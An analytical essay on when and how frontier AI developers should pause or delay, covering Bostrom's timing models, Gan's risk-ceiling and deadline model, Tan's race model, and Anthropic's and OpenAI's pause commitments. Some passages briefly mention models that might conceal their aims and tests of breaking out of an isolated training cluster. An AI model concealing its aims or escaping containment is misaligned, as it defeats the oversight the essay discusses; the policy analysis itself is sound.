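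Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and the gamble with everyone's lives is arguably worse, since the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

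Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology, even if the expected deaths are equal. The critic replied that the later models still favor launching at very high risks. With a 50 percent risk today and 5 percent yearly progress, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. Bostrom's answer addresses the 97 percent figure but does little to make a 32 percent chance of extinction more acceptable.

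Bostrom accepts that medicine might also improve without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a delay. If death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a system that exists now, with a 50 percent risk, would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate, it would be 14.9 years. Critics complain that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He considers a quick fall in death rates unlikely because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The same obstacles would slow treatments that a superintelligence discovered, at least at first, yet his models assume that death rates fall as soon as it launches.

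In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper more broadly. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He accuses Bostrom of writing the paper so that readers will take it as a case for speed, while Bostrom can still say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström dreads the prospect of policymakers using it.

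Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another critic by pointing out that someone can analyse the odds of surgery to help a patient choose, even though the patient makes the final decision. But a patient risks only their own life, whereas a developer that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would have refused.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not present his results as policy advice, partly because real pauses can go badly. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later when it would help. Poor rules can produce paperwork without reducing the danger. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects exempt on national security grounds. A pause in development may also create a compute overhang. A pause meant to be short may never end, in which case nobody gets the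 benefits.

He finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a rival catches up. In early 2026 he estimated that the leader was a few months ahead. That lead would at best be long enough for a pause of 3.6 months, and probably not for one of 1.3 years.

### Ordinary model releases

Bostrom's method also applies to ordinary AI releases, but it justifies much lower risks than the ones he calculates, because no AI model on sale today will give anyone 1,400 years of life. Suppose a new model would add one week to the average person's life, mostly by speeding up medical research. By his simplest formula, releasing it would be justified only if the chance of it killing everyone were at most 0.05 percent.

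If the benefit builds up evenly over 40 years, releasing the model six weeks late would take about half an hour of life from each person, much less than the whole week. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by slightly more than one in a million. For a disaster that killed 10 million people, each of whom lost 40 years, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.1 percentage points. Six weeks of testing could plausibly do that for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but almost certainly not for a small update to a chatbot.

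The one-week figure is invented, and it leaves out benefits other than longer life, such as higher incomes and more useful products. But older models stay in service during a delay, so people miss only the improvement. A developer can also reduce the loss by giving early access to the users who would do the most good with the new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If medical researchers have the model while the developer finishes its tests, patients may lose very little.

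## Should a delay end on a date or when a condition is met?

A developer that delays until a set date knows in advance what the delay will cost, but not how dangerous the model will still be when the date arrives. Waiting until a condition is met, such as a passed test, holds the risk to a set level, but the developer can't predict the cost because nobody knows how long the wait will last.

In the earlier example, a finished model would carry a hazard of 0.10 if the developer released it today. The developer could release it after six months, or once the hazard has fallen to 0.05. The table compares the two plans, ignoring the danger of waiting.

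| Safety research halves the hazard every | Hazard at release after six months | Wait until the hazard is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.025 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 0.050 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 0.071 | 12 months |
| Never | 0.100 | Forever |

If research halves the hazard every six months, the plans are identical. The choice between them matters because nobody knows how fast research works.

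Gan compares this choice to one economists have long studied in pollution policy, between a tax and a limit. A tax sets what a firm pays per tonne but leaves its emissions uncertain, while a limit caps emissions at an uncertain cost. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit is better when the harm from extra pollution rises steeply, and a tax is better when the cost of cutting pollution rises steeply. By the same reasoning, a condition suits a model whose dangers grow quickly if the tests fall short, and a date suits a developer whose losses would jump once a rival overtook it. A frontier developer may face both problems, which is why some proposals limit both risk and delay.

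### The 2023 dispute over indefinite pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite.

That September, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on pausing AI. Matthew Barnett argued that people who campaigned for a pause might get an indefinite one, which would probably do more harm than good. He pointed out that past moratoriums on technology had tended either to end quickly or to become lasting bans, as with human cloning. He added that a ban on AI would need stricter enforcement every year, because better chips and methods would let smaller groups build the same systems. Holly Elmore, a campaigner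 for a pause, argued for a worldwide one with no end date. Her side reasoned that the danger was the reason to pause, so it made no sense to resume on a set date if the danger remained.

Barnett's worry is reasonable, but a delay with a condition can end. In one of the best-known short moratoriums, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and most of that work could resume after they agreed on containment rules the next year. They had a fairly clear idea of what a safe laboratory would look like. AI developers have no comparable standard for a model that might be hiding its aims, so they could take much longer to meet a similar condition.

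The dispute returned in late 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, answered that a pause in every relevant country would remove the first reason, and asked whether Amodei would then support an indefinite one. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That is a promise of an indefinite delay, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition for starting it had been met.

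### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

In a November 2026 paper, Gan examines whether a regulator can limit both the danger and the delay. Gan considers a company whose compute doubles every six months during takeoff. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research (which makes the next model stronger) and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, but progress speeds up so much that the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

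Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects people from later models as well as the current one. The hazard per month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the newest model and *v* is how fast capability is rising. *h* is the state hazard and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Every increase of ln 2 in *S* halves the hazard. When the company puts the usual 5 percent of its compute into safety research, *S* grows by about 0.086 a month, which produces the 8.3 percent monthly reduction in hazard mentioned earlier. If it puts in all its compute, *S* grows by about 0.236 a month.

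The regulator makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard at 4.92 percent a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The second is a development deadline, which requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake the company halfway through takeoff, even if the company later caught up. Takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, so under the deadline it may last at most 30 months.

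### Why the two promises can conflict

Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling, since 2^5.8 is about 57.

If the company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months of safety work, which fits within the 30 months allowed. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34.4 months, and the company must break one of the promises.

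Let *a* be the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of Gan's assumed value. Both promises are possible only if

*a* ≥ ln(57) / (0.236 × 30) ≈ 0.57.

The regulator has to set the rules before it knows productivity, *a*. If *a* could be anything down to zero, no deadline, however late, is compatible with the ceiling in every case. The regulator can guarantee both a deadline and the ceiling only if it has evidence that *a* is above some minimum.

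Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because it was calculated as if every chip went to safety research for the whole period, leaving none to build the stronger models. Gan therefore looks for a plan a company could carry out. In his main plan, the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then, this takes only an eighth of its compute, and the rest goes to safety research until takeoff ends.

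Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. This threshold is above the minimum partly because advancing to the last model carries step hazard as well as state hazard, so the company needs one more halving. Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the 75 percent figure assumes a productivity of 1, and full speed would be more dangerous if safety research were less productive.

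### What customers give up

Gan measures how much of the value of AI services customers lose. Under the main plan, they lose 13 percent over five years. This share is fairly low because services grow rapidly, so most of the five-year value comes after takeoff. Customers lose all of the value in the first two years because the company doesn't serve them until month 30.

Better evidence about safety research makes the promises cheaper. The next table compares the main plan with two others that give customers more.

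| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Catastrophe risk at a productivity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | All | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | About half | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | About half | 4.7% | 9% |

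A regulator that could rule out a productivity below 1 could therefore choose the second plan and cut the five-year loss by more than two-thirds. The third plan would exceed the ceiling at a productivity of 1, even though its overall risk is only slightly higher than the second plan's.

The main plan would be very hard for a real company to follow. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the company does, but companies pay for chips partly with money from customers. Anthropic, for example, could hardly meet its chip and server commitments after 30 months without sales. A government would probably have to pay, or the company would have to keep some customers and accept more risk or a longer delay.

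### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so they are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. He infers the productivity of safety research from the project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This required him to assume that the regime works like a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff.

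Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the starting risk are much lower, between 5 and 10 percent. He finds that a lower starting risk leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds unchanged, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the starting risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the company would need only about six months of safety work instead of 17.2, and could much more easily keep both promises.

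Slower progress also helps. With a 36-month takeoff, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, though customers then lose 43 percent of five-year services under the main plan. But if half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones by the end of takeoff, the main plan needs a productivity of about 1.07, more than Gan's best guess.

The model leaves out rivals and uses a fixed 12-month deadline instead, so the deadline stays the same whether a rival also slows down, steals the leader's weights or doubles its spending. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard, which no one can do yet. METR could not even measure Anthropic's research speed-up precisely, and a monthly chance of catastrophe is far harder to estimate. The paper is most useful for showing that, whatever the numbers are, a strict limit on danger and a strict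 limit on delay can both be kept only if safety research works fast enough.

### A monthly ceiling does not fix the total risk

Setting a condition also does not fix the total risk in this model. A company that spent all 30 months at the ceiling would have about a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than at full speed. The plans in the table do much better because their hazard is below the ceiling most of the time, which the ceiling itself does not guarantee.

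Gan tests a rule under which a company runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down as much as necessary. The rule delays development by one year at a productivity of 1, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk regardless of productivity, then at a quarter of the assumed productivity the rule raises the risk to about 95 percent, because people live for years alongside models just under the ceiling. A rule that fixes how much compute goes to each use keeps the delay at one year and lowers the risk to about 60 percent.

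These results depend on how Gan adjusts the hazards. In another version, where weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling still lowers the risk when research is half as productive, although the delay is almost 33 months. A regulator could avoid the problem by capping the total hazard over the whole takeoff, which would directly limit the probability of catastrophe. Safety research would still have to be productive enough to meet the cap by the deadline.

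### The case for a date

A date is easy to check. If a company announces that it will not release a model before 1 June, anyone can see whether it kept its word. By contrast, OpenAI's September 2026 pause had no set date, and outsiders still do not know when it ended.

A date also limits how much ground a rival can gain. A company four months ahead can wait six weeks and be fairly sure of keeping its lead, which makes it easier to persuade investors and staff to accept the delay. The company also has to make a decision when the date arrives, whereas a delay with no end date can drag on because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

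Gan gives another reason to set the length by the lead. He proves that, among pauses after which the company repeats its original path, the safest choice is always either no pause or one that uses the whole lead. This differs from the earlier example, where the best wait was about seven months, because safety research in Gan's model also makes the waiting itself less dangerous. If he is right, a company with good reason to pause should base the length on its rivals' progress rather than its own test results. But the proof considers only catastrophe risk, and a company would also count lost revenue.

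A delay that ends on a date can run out with nothing learned. Gan compares two 12-month pauses, each at its best starting point. In one, the company moves compute from capability research to safety research, and the risk falls from 75 to about 20 percent. In the other, it uses all its compute to serve customers, and the risk falls only to about 63 percent. A date also gives the company little reason to hurry with safety work, because the pause will end on the same day whether or not anyone does it.

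A fixed date can also put the delay at the wrong time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a pause at the usual level of safety research helps if it starts early but raises the risk if it starts after about month 16. By then the current model is too dangerous to live with for long, and little of the danger is ahead. Waiting for stronger models before pausing makes sense only if those models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also become less useful. With both effects, the best time to start moves from the beginning of takeoff to about month nine, which lowers the risk by a further three percentage points.

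### The case for a condition

Ending a delay when a condition is met fits the reason for the delay. If a company is waiting because its safeguards might fail, it should wait until it has good evidence that they work, and no longer. A condition also rewards safety work, since the company can release its model sooner if its researchers solve the problem sooner.

The same incentive can lead a company to declare the condition met too early. It might choose an easy test, read an unclear result generously, or change the rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes an example from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold and the company could not be sure they would be safe. It did so partly because an executive saw little sense in binding the company alone while competitors were "blazing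 ahead".

Companies often label promises of this kind as preliminary, which fits Karnofsky's advice to start with imperfect rules and improve them. This approach is fair for rules about which tests to run, but much less reassuring for rules about when to stop, because a company is most likely to revise those when stopping would be most expensive.

Conditions can also fail if nobody knows how to meet them, as Barnett feared. The best conditions are therefore ones researchers have a realistic chance of meeting, such as isolating a training cluster from the internet and having an outside team try and fail to break out of it.

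On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of conditions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before it crosses each threshold. Developers could keep working below the next threshold while they built the safeguards for it, rather than having to pass a single all-or-nothing test. But Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, points out that the proposal gives no numbers, timetable or enforcement body. Without these, nobody can tell whether a company is about to cross a threshold.

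### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On the same day, Anthropic announced a small restriction that starts when a condition is met and ends on a set date. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the wait could grow longer over time.

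In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. One such wait per generation would then delay that point by only 84 days.

The real delay would probably be even shorter, because capability researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. Suppose that the new model would make their work *g* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, they do what would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new model, so the next model arrives

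*W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days late.

| New model speeds up research by | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50 percent | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100 percent | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If each model sped up research by 20 percent, 14-day waits over six generations would delay progress by only two weeks in total. Even if each model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be six weeks. Still, the rule has the advantage that the delay grows with the danger it is meant to address, because waiting barely slows a company while AI contributes little to research and slows it more as AI contributes more.

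Gan's closest equivalent is a rule that makes capability researchers use an older model throughout takeoff. In his main scenario, a lag of 21 months uses up the whole year of lead but lowers the risk of catastrophe by only about 7 percentage points, because it slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. The lag raises the risk by about 17 points if safety research achieves nothing, but lowers it by 19 points if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. Exempting safety researchers from the lag therefore matters a great deal, since the wait is most valuable if they can do much more with the new model than with the old one.

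The exemption is also the easiest part to abuse, since much research makes models both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei's essay does not call for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of work done with the new model. Such a log would take little effort to keep, and the outside evaluators already working inside Anthropic could inspect it.

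### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. As Häggström quotes the proposal, the wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could "increase it substantially". During the wait, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

A 90-day wait is much more useful for testing than a 14-day one. METR's study of research speed inside Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar study of a new model would fit within 90 days but not within 14. If a developer finished a stronger model every ten weeks, a 90-day wait would also keep its capability researchers at least one model behind the newest at all times, while a 14-day wait would keep them behind only a fifth of the time.

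The agency's power to lengthen the wait adds a condition to the date. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay offers no bill text for this rule, so legislators would have to work out the details, importantly including what happens if the agency does nothing. If the wait ends automatically, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through without examining it. If the wait continues until the agency approves the model, the same agency could hold up a safe model for months, and the 60 to 90 days would become a minimum. An automatic end seems better for models that resemble earlier ones, and required approval for models that cross a serious danger threshold.

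Legislators would also need to say whether the agency could extend the delay for a single model or only for all of them. With single-model extensions, the agency could respond directly to what testers find. A general extension is harder for any one company to lobby against, but it would also delay developers whose models had passed every test.

The definition of a new frontier model also matters, because a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant on its own. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a full wait would close most of this loophole.

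### A dated pause with a review

A developer can also set a date for reviewing a delay rather than ending it. Anthropic, for example, has postponed its next training run and may extend the postponement in January. Investors and rivals know when to expect a decision, and Anthropic can keep waiting if the work is unfinished. But Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, so the arrangement depends heavily on trust in the company.

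A stronger version would name the safeguards in advance, let outside evaluators publish their findings before the review, and limit the number of extensions. For example, a company could delay a release for 12 weeks and allow two extensions of six weeks each. By the earlier estimate, this would postpone up to about $8 billion in revenue for a company of Anthropic's size, or $16 billion with both extensions, so the company would know the likely upper limit before it started.

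The company would still have to decide in advance what to do if the safeguards were not ready after 24 weeks. Gan's result means that careful planning cannot always prevent this, because research may be too slow to meet both the condition and the deadline. If the remaining worry were misuse by customers, the company could release the model to a small group of vetted users and keep working on the safeguards. If the worry were that the model might be concealing its aims, a restricted release would not remove the danger, and the company should be ready to abandon the model and train another.

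## When would one developer wait alone?

A developer can set limits on its own delay, but it has no guarantee that its rivals will wait too. Waiting can still be worthwhile if its lead is longer than the delay, if it would bear the losses from an accident itself, if customers or staff reward caution, or if it can earn money from the model in the meantime.

### What one company gains and loses

Suppose a delay lowers the chance of a serious accident by *p*, and an accident would cost the company itself *A*. The delay also earns goodwill worth *G* and leaves room for limited sales worth *M*. Against this, it postpones revenue worth *C* and adds a probability *q* that a rival gets ahead, which would cost the company *K*. Waiting alone pays when

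*pA* + *G* + *M* > *C* + *qK*.

The table applies this to a six-week delay at a leader worth $1 trillion and at a laggard a tenth as large. The $4 billion of postponed revenue is the earlier estimate for a company of Anthropic's size, and the other figures are invented. In both cases, the delay lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and an accident would destroy 30 percent of the company's value.

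| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Accident losses avoided | $3.0 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Goodwill | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Limited sales during the delay | $1.0 billion | None |
| **Total gain** | **$4.5 billion** | **$0.35 billion** |
| Revenue postponed | $4.0 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Expected loss to rivals | None | $0.30 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$4.0 billion** | **$0.70 billion** |

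The leader waits and the laggard releases, although delay would make both models safer by the same amount. But the leader gains little by waiting. If losing first place would cost it $50 billion, a 1 percent chance of losing it would cancel the whole gain from waiting. A company three months ahead can reasonably ignore this risk for six weeks, but not for six months. The laggard has no lead to protect it while it waits, and each week gives its rivals another chance to launch something that makes its model hard to sell.

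Accidents can be expensive for the company that causes them even when outsiders are the main victims. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A 20 percent overhead on all of Anthropic's computing costs would be about $1.8 billion every six months at early 2026 levels.

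Being close to failure makes a lagging developer less careful, because it has little left to lose if its model causes an accident, and a successful launch might save it. Small size alone doesn't have this effect, because a smaller company has less revenue to postpone as well as less value to lose.

The evidence that people reward caution comes mainly from hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, but still works to some extent for others.

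In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important it is. He also objects that a safety-minded leader pushes rivals to build stronger AI faster, as well as to copy its safeguards.

Amodei says customers sometimes respond as recruits do, but this is harder to confirm. Anthropic's large share of spending on Vercel, for example, may show only that customers wanted the best model. A developer that is behind could use caution to stand out when hiring, but it would struggle to sell a weaker model on caution alone.

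### The "suicide region"

The inequality above assumes that the company's own accident losses depend on its own decision. Tan considers a race in which they don't. Two developers are competing to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and the first developer wins a prize *V*, while the second gets nothing. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

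first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* > *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is 100, deploying costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The first developer then expects to lose 130 (80 − 200 − 10), and the second expects to lose 200. Each would rather be first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

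Tan calls this situation the suicide region. In the example, it covers every prize between 12.5 and 262.5. Below 12.5, going first isn't worth the cost of deploying. Above 262.5, the prize is large enough to justify the risk to the developer itself. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 512.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which a developer deploys at an expected loss.

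In an ordinary technology race, waiting is a hedge. If a rival rushes out a faulty product, the rival bears the losses and the company that waited learns from the failure. In Tan's race, the failure also ruins the company that waited, so delaying has no value as a hedge. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where not attacking can preserve the peace and a more destructive weapon makes each side more reluctant to strike first.

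### How much depends on Tan's assumptions

The result is correct for the race Tan describes, but that race is extreme. Both developers are ready to deploy, their systems are equally safe, the winner takes everything, and the first deployment ends the game. Changing these assumptions matters much more than adding developers, which Tan argues would not change the result because each would still face the same catastrophe whoever deployed first.

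If the second developer would still get a share *S* of the prize, for example, and the first would get the rest, the advantage of going first falls to (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. With the numbers above, that advantage disappears once *S* reaches about 44 percent. AI companies have shared their market so far, but Tan expects AGI to be different because it would give the winner military as well as commercial dominance.

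Ordinary model releases also don't end the race. If a rival's model carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the company releases one with a separate 20 percent risk, the total risk rises to 36 percent. By staying out, the company avoids an expected loss of 160, which is more than the whole prize. The catastrophe no longer cancels out when the company compares releasing with waiting, because its own release adds to the danger even if the rival has already deployed.

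Losses that fall only on the developer that deploys would also discourage it from deploying. In the example, going first has an advantage of 70. If a failure cost the first developer 350 more than the second, that advantage would disappear, because a 20 percent chance of losing 350 is an expected loss of 70. But 350 is three and a half times the prize, and a company might not have that much to lose.

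This last point bears on Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. OpenAI did slow down after the attack on Hugging Face, but this doesn't clearly refute the prediction. Tan allows for warning shots that change what developers themselves stand to gain or lose, and the attack hurt OpenAI in particular. The situation was also far from a race to deploy AGI.

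### Developers that trust themselves more than their rivals

Tan drops the assumption of equal safety in a second version of the model. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If the rival goes first, the developer now expects to lose 300 instead of 200. Going first has become more attractive by

*D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival)) = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

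Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example, it is so large that the developer would deploy a system worth nothing just to stop its rival from deploying a worse one. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

Under the same formula, waiting can also be the better choice. If the rival's system had a 90 percent chance of being safe, the developer would expect to lose 100 by letting the rival go first and 130 by going first itself. A laggard that knew it was less careful than its rival would therefore wait. But few companies are likely to see themselves that way. Tan cites Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified competing at the frontier by claiming that their own company has a better approach to safety.

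Amodei rejects this description of his strategy, the Race to the Top. He writes that it works by setting an example and does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that a company influences the others more when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### What a lead changes

Waiting makes deployment safer in Tan's model because more time spent on safety research raises the probability that the system is safe. Neither developer in the model can use that time, since the other could deploy at any moment, but a developer with a secure lead can.

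Suppose the rival can't deploy for some months, and research halves the risk of catastrophe every six months, as in the earlier example of a finished model. The leader's expected payoff then improves as follows.

| Months waited | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff from deploying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −130 |
| 3 | 14% | −66 |
| 6 | 10% | −20 |
| 8 | 8% | +3 |
| 12 | 5% | +35 |

Removing a percentage point of risk is now worth 11 to the leader, or 1 percent of *V* + *D*, so the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one makes waiting more valuable. With a lead of about eight months, the leader could wait until it expected to gain from deploying. With a three-month lead, it could halve its expected loss, but it would then be back in Tan's race.

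No leading American developer is likely to be eight months ahead of the others. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Tan argues that reliable monitoring of rivals would let a leader stop racing while the others were still far from being able to deploy. But a laggard that learned from monitoring that its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system at once, because it would have nothing to gain by waiting.

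### Project Glasswing

A company that waits can lose less by letting a few customers use the model. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

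The partners were to use the model for defence, such as finding flaws in their own systems and testing whether attackers could break in. They agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Microsoft Azure's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, a catalogue page for cloud customers, also gives priority to defensive cybersecurity.

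Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, or a little under $2 million per organisation on average. After that, it charged $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A security review in which the model read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $375. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The project gave defenders a head start. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers had fixed that flaw before the announcement. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, so waiting without giving defenders access would have wasted much of its lead.

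The project probably did much less to replace lost sales. The first participants had free credits, so they may have paid Anthropic very little at the start. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. About 200 participants would each have to spend $10 million in six weeks to recover even half of a $4 billion loss from a delay. A restricted release on this scale reduces a delay's harm to the public much more than it reduces the company's own loss.

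A developer behind its competitors would find the arrangement harder to copy. Large companies accepted Anthropic's terms to get a model that was much better at this work than anything they could buy. If a stronger model were already on general sale, they would have little reason to accept restrictions on a weaker one. Even the leader gives up some of its advantage, because its partners may include competitors such as Google, which develops its own frontier models.

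A shortage of chips could also explain why Anthropic released Mythos Preview so narrowly. The company was growing so fast that it may have had little computing capacity to spare, and the model's price suggests it was expensive to run. If the chips were already serving paying customers, a general release would have displaced some of those sales. Holding the model back would then have cost Anthropic only the extra profit Mythos could have earned on the same chips.

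The terms of access fit the safety explanation better than the chip shortage explanation. A company that was only short of chips could have sold the model to the highest bidders, whatever they wanted it for. Anthropic instead chose participants by the kind of work they did, and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making models like Mythos widely available. In October 2026, it introduced three levels of access for qualified security professionals, and it still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. A chip shortage may still have made the decision easier, and if so, the project is weaker evidence that a company with spare capacity would do the same.

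### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The October 2024 revision kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This commitment applied whatever other developers did, so it was a promise to wait alone.

People disagree about how firm the promise was. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that this was Anthropic's fault. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company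 would delay "if needed". The commenter thinks it would be strange to read this as allowing an exception whenever rivals kept going.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, ties any duty to delay to what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

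If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it also promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The duty to delay when in the lead will probably seldom apply. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that reaches the threshold for doubled progress. By METR's estimate, Anthropic may be close to meeting the second test. But its rivals are only a few months behind, so it could hardly have clear evidence that none of them would soon catch up. The clause also doesn't define how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic decides whether it has one.

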